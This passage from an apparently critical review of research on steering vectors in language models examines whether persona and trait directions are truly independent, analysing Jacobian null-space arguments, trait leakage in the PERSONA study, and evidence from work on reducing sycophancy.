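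|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 2.68 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 79% |

The right answer stays the more likely one in every row, so many benchmarks would miss the loss. The effect on a real model is harder to predict. Later layers add their own output, which makes the push a smaller share of the total. But attention and the MLP steps don't respond in proportion to their input, so shrinking that input uniformly can change what they compute. Wang's best results came from pushes of strength 6 to 8, but the paper doesn't report the length of the activation vectors, so it's unclear which row of the table applies.

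*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on refusal showing that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent when a researcher intervenes on them. The paper proposes a stricter criterion: two directions are independent only if editing one leaves the other unaffected, including through the non-linear steps in later layers. Wang's claim would need a test of this kind on a persona direction and a direction the model uses for reasoning.

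### Many vectors can produce one trait

To say that "the" persona direction is perpendicular to something, a researcher has to assume that there is only one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that there are infinitely many. For a small push αv, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change = α J v

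where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly each output score responds to each entry of the activation. The *null space* of J contains every vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector has no effect, because

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

So v and v + v₀ steer the model identically, to this approximation, although they point in different directions.

This would make a low cosine easy to obtain. Suppose v has a cosine of 0.5 with a direction that the model uses for reasoning. Adding an inert vector that is perpendicular to both and 4.9 times as long as v makes the total five times as long as v and reduces the cosine to 0.1. The combined vector still has the same dot product with the reasoning direction as v and does the same damage.

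The algebra is correct, but it only applies if J has a null space. J could have none, because a model has many more possible tokens than activation entries. J also differs between prompts, and v₀ would have to be inert for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the dimensions are inert, but they infer this from how activations vary over 200 prompts, not from J. If each prompt supplied one activation, the data could span at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of a 4,096-dimensional space would show no variation in any model. They acknowledge that they haven't shown this low-variation space to be J's null space.

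In their main experiment, they steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and politeness. They then added a random vector perpendicular to v and measured the change in trait scores with Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). The average effect was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

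But each random vector had length 1, and the paper doesn't report the length of v. If v had length 10, the addition would turn v by less than 6 degrees, and the test would compare two nearly identical vectors. The appendix has a better test, in which the random vector was as long as v. The table shows how far this addition moved the output scores, as a percentage of how far v moved them.

| Trait | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
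|---|---|---|
| Formality | 94% | 54% |
| Sentiment | 93% | 71% |
| Truthfulness | 105% | 59% |
| Politeness | 100% | 84% |
| Agreeableness | 85% | 71% |

In Qwen, adding a random perpendicular vector changed the output about as much as steering did, whereas a vector with no effect would have produced a change near zero. The change may not have affected the trait, but the outputs were certainly not equivalent.

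Venkatesh and Kurapath read the same data differently. They divide the output change from adding the perpendicular vector to v by the change from replacing v with an unrelated random vector of the same length. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen, and they take any value below 1 as evidence that perpendicular additions are less disruptive. But a model that responded equally to every direction would give 1/√2, or about 0.71, because adding the perpendicular vector moves v by one length of v, while replacing v with the random vector moves it by about √2 lengths. Llama's lower ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, would be expected if v changes the output more than a random vector does, which suggests that the direction of v matters.

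They also compared v with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were 123 degrees apart, but steering with either gave similar scores. Both may steer equally well, or neither may have changed the score much.

There is better evidence that different vectors can have similar effects. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), steering with vectors for critical characters reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as steering with a vector made for that purpose. The cosines between the two kinds of vector were all below 0.17, but the paper warns that low cosines don't establish separate mechanisms. Steering towards the scientist or the contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while in Qwen, steering away from them reduced it.

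Behaviour alone can't always show which factor an edit changed, either. In the earlier example, where the score is the sum of a persona entry and a fact entry, adding (−2, 0) changes only the persona, and adding (0, −2) changes only the fact. These edits are perpendicular but lower the score equally, so someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell them apart. Locatello and colleagues' theorem describes a similar ambiguity in data. For speaker and phone directions, too, the removal tests were better evidence than the angles.

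### What happens to one trait when another moves?

*PERSONA* describes its vectors for ten personality traits as approximately orthogonal, but some pairs have large cosines, such as 0.60 for nervous and careless and −0.71 for calm and careless. Steering strongly along the "nervous" vector raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100, and also raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2.

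The study calls this side effect predictable and small. It was predictable in one test, where adding the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous" together raised carelessness to 11.2, exactly the sum of their separate effects. But a predictable side effect is still leakage, and the cosine predicted its size poorly. A push of the same strength along "careless" raises carelessness by 93.4 points. If side effects were proportional to the cosine, the "nervous" push would have raised it by about 56 points, nearly four times the actual figure. The vectors may differ in length, and the scores don't rise linearly, so the angle alone can't predict the effect.

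Another pair, "outgoing" and "compassionate", was much more independent. With the push along "outgoing" held fixed, changing the push along "compassionate" moved agreeableness from 85.3 to 98.4 in the main layer, while extraversion stayed within 1.2 points of its level without the "compassionate" push in each of five layers. *PERSONA* presents this as proof that its vectors are causally independent, but one favourable pair can't establish that for all ten, especially when "nervous" and "careless" were less independent.

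The study's test of capability is also weak. MMLU scores changed by no more than a point in three models, but the system sets the steering strength for each prompt, and it set strengths close to zero on MMLU.

Forcing trait vectors to be perpendicular, as Wang's penalty does for the columns of W, can make steering less effective. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that steering became much weaker when it removed all overlap between the Big Five vectors, so it separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. The overlap evidently contributed to the vectors' effect. Similarly, removing a reasoning direction from a persona vector might reduce the damage to reasoning because the vector also changes the persona less.
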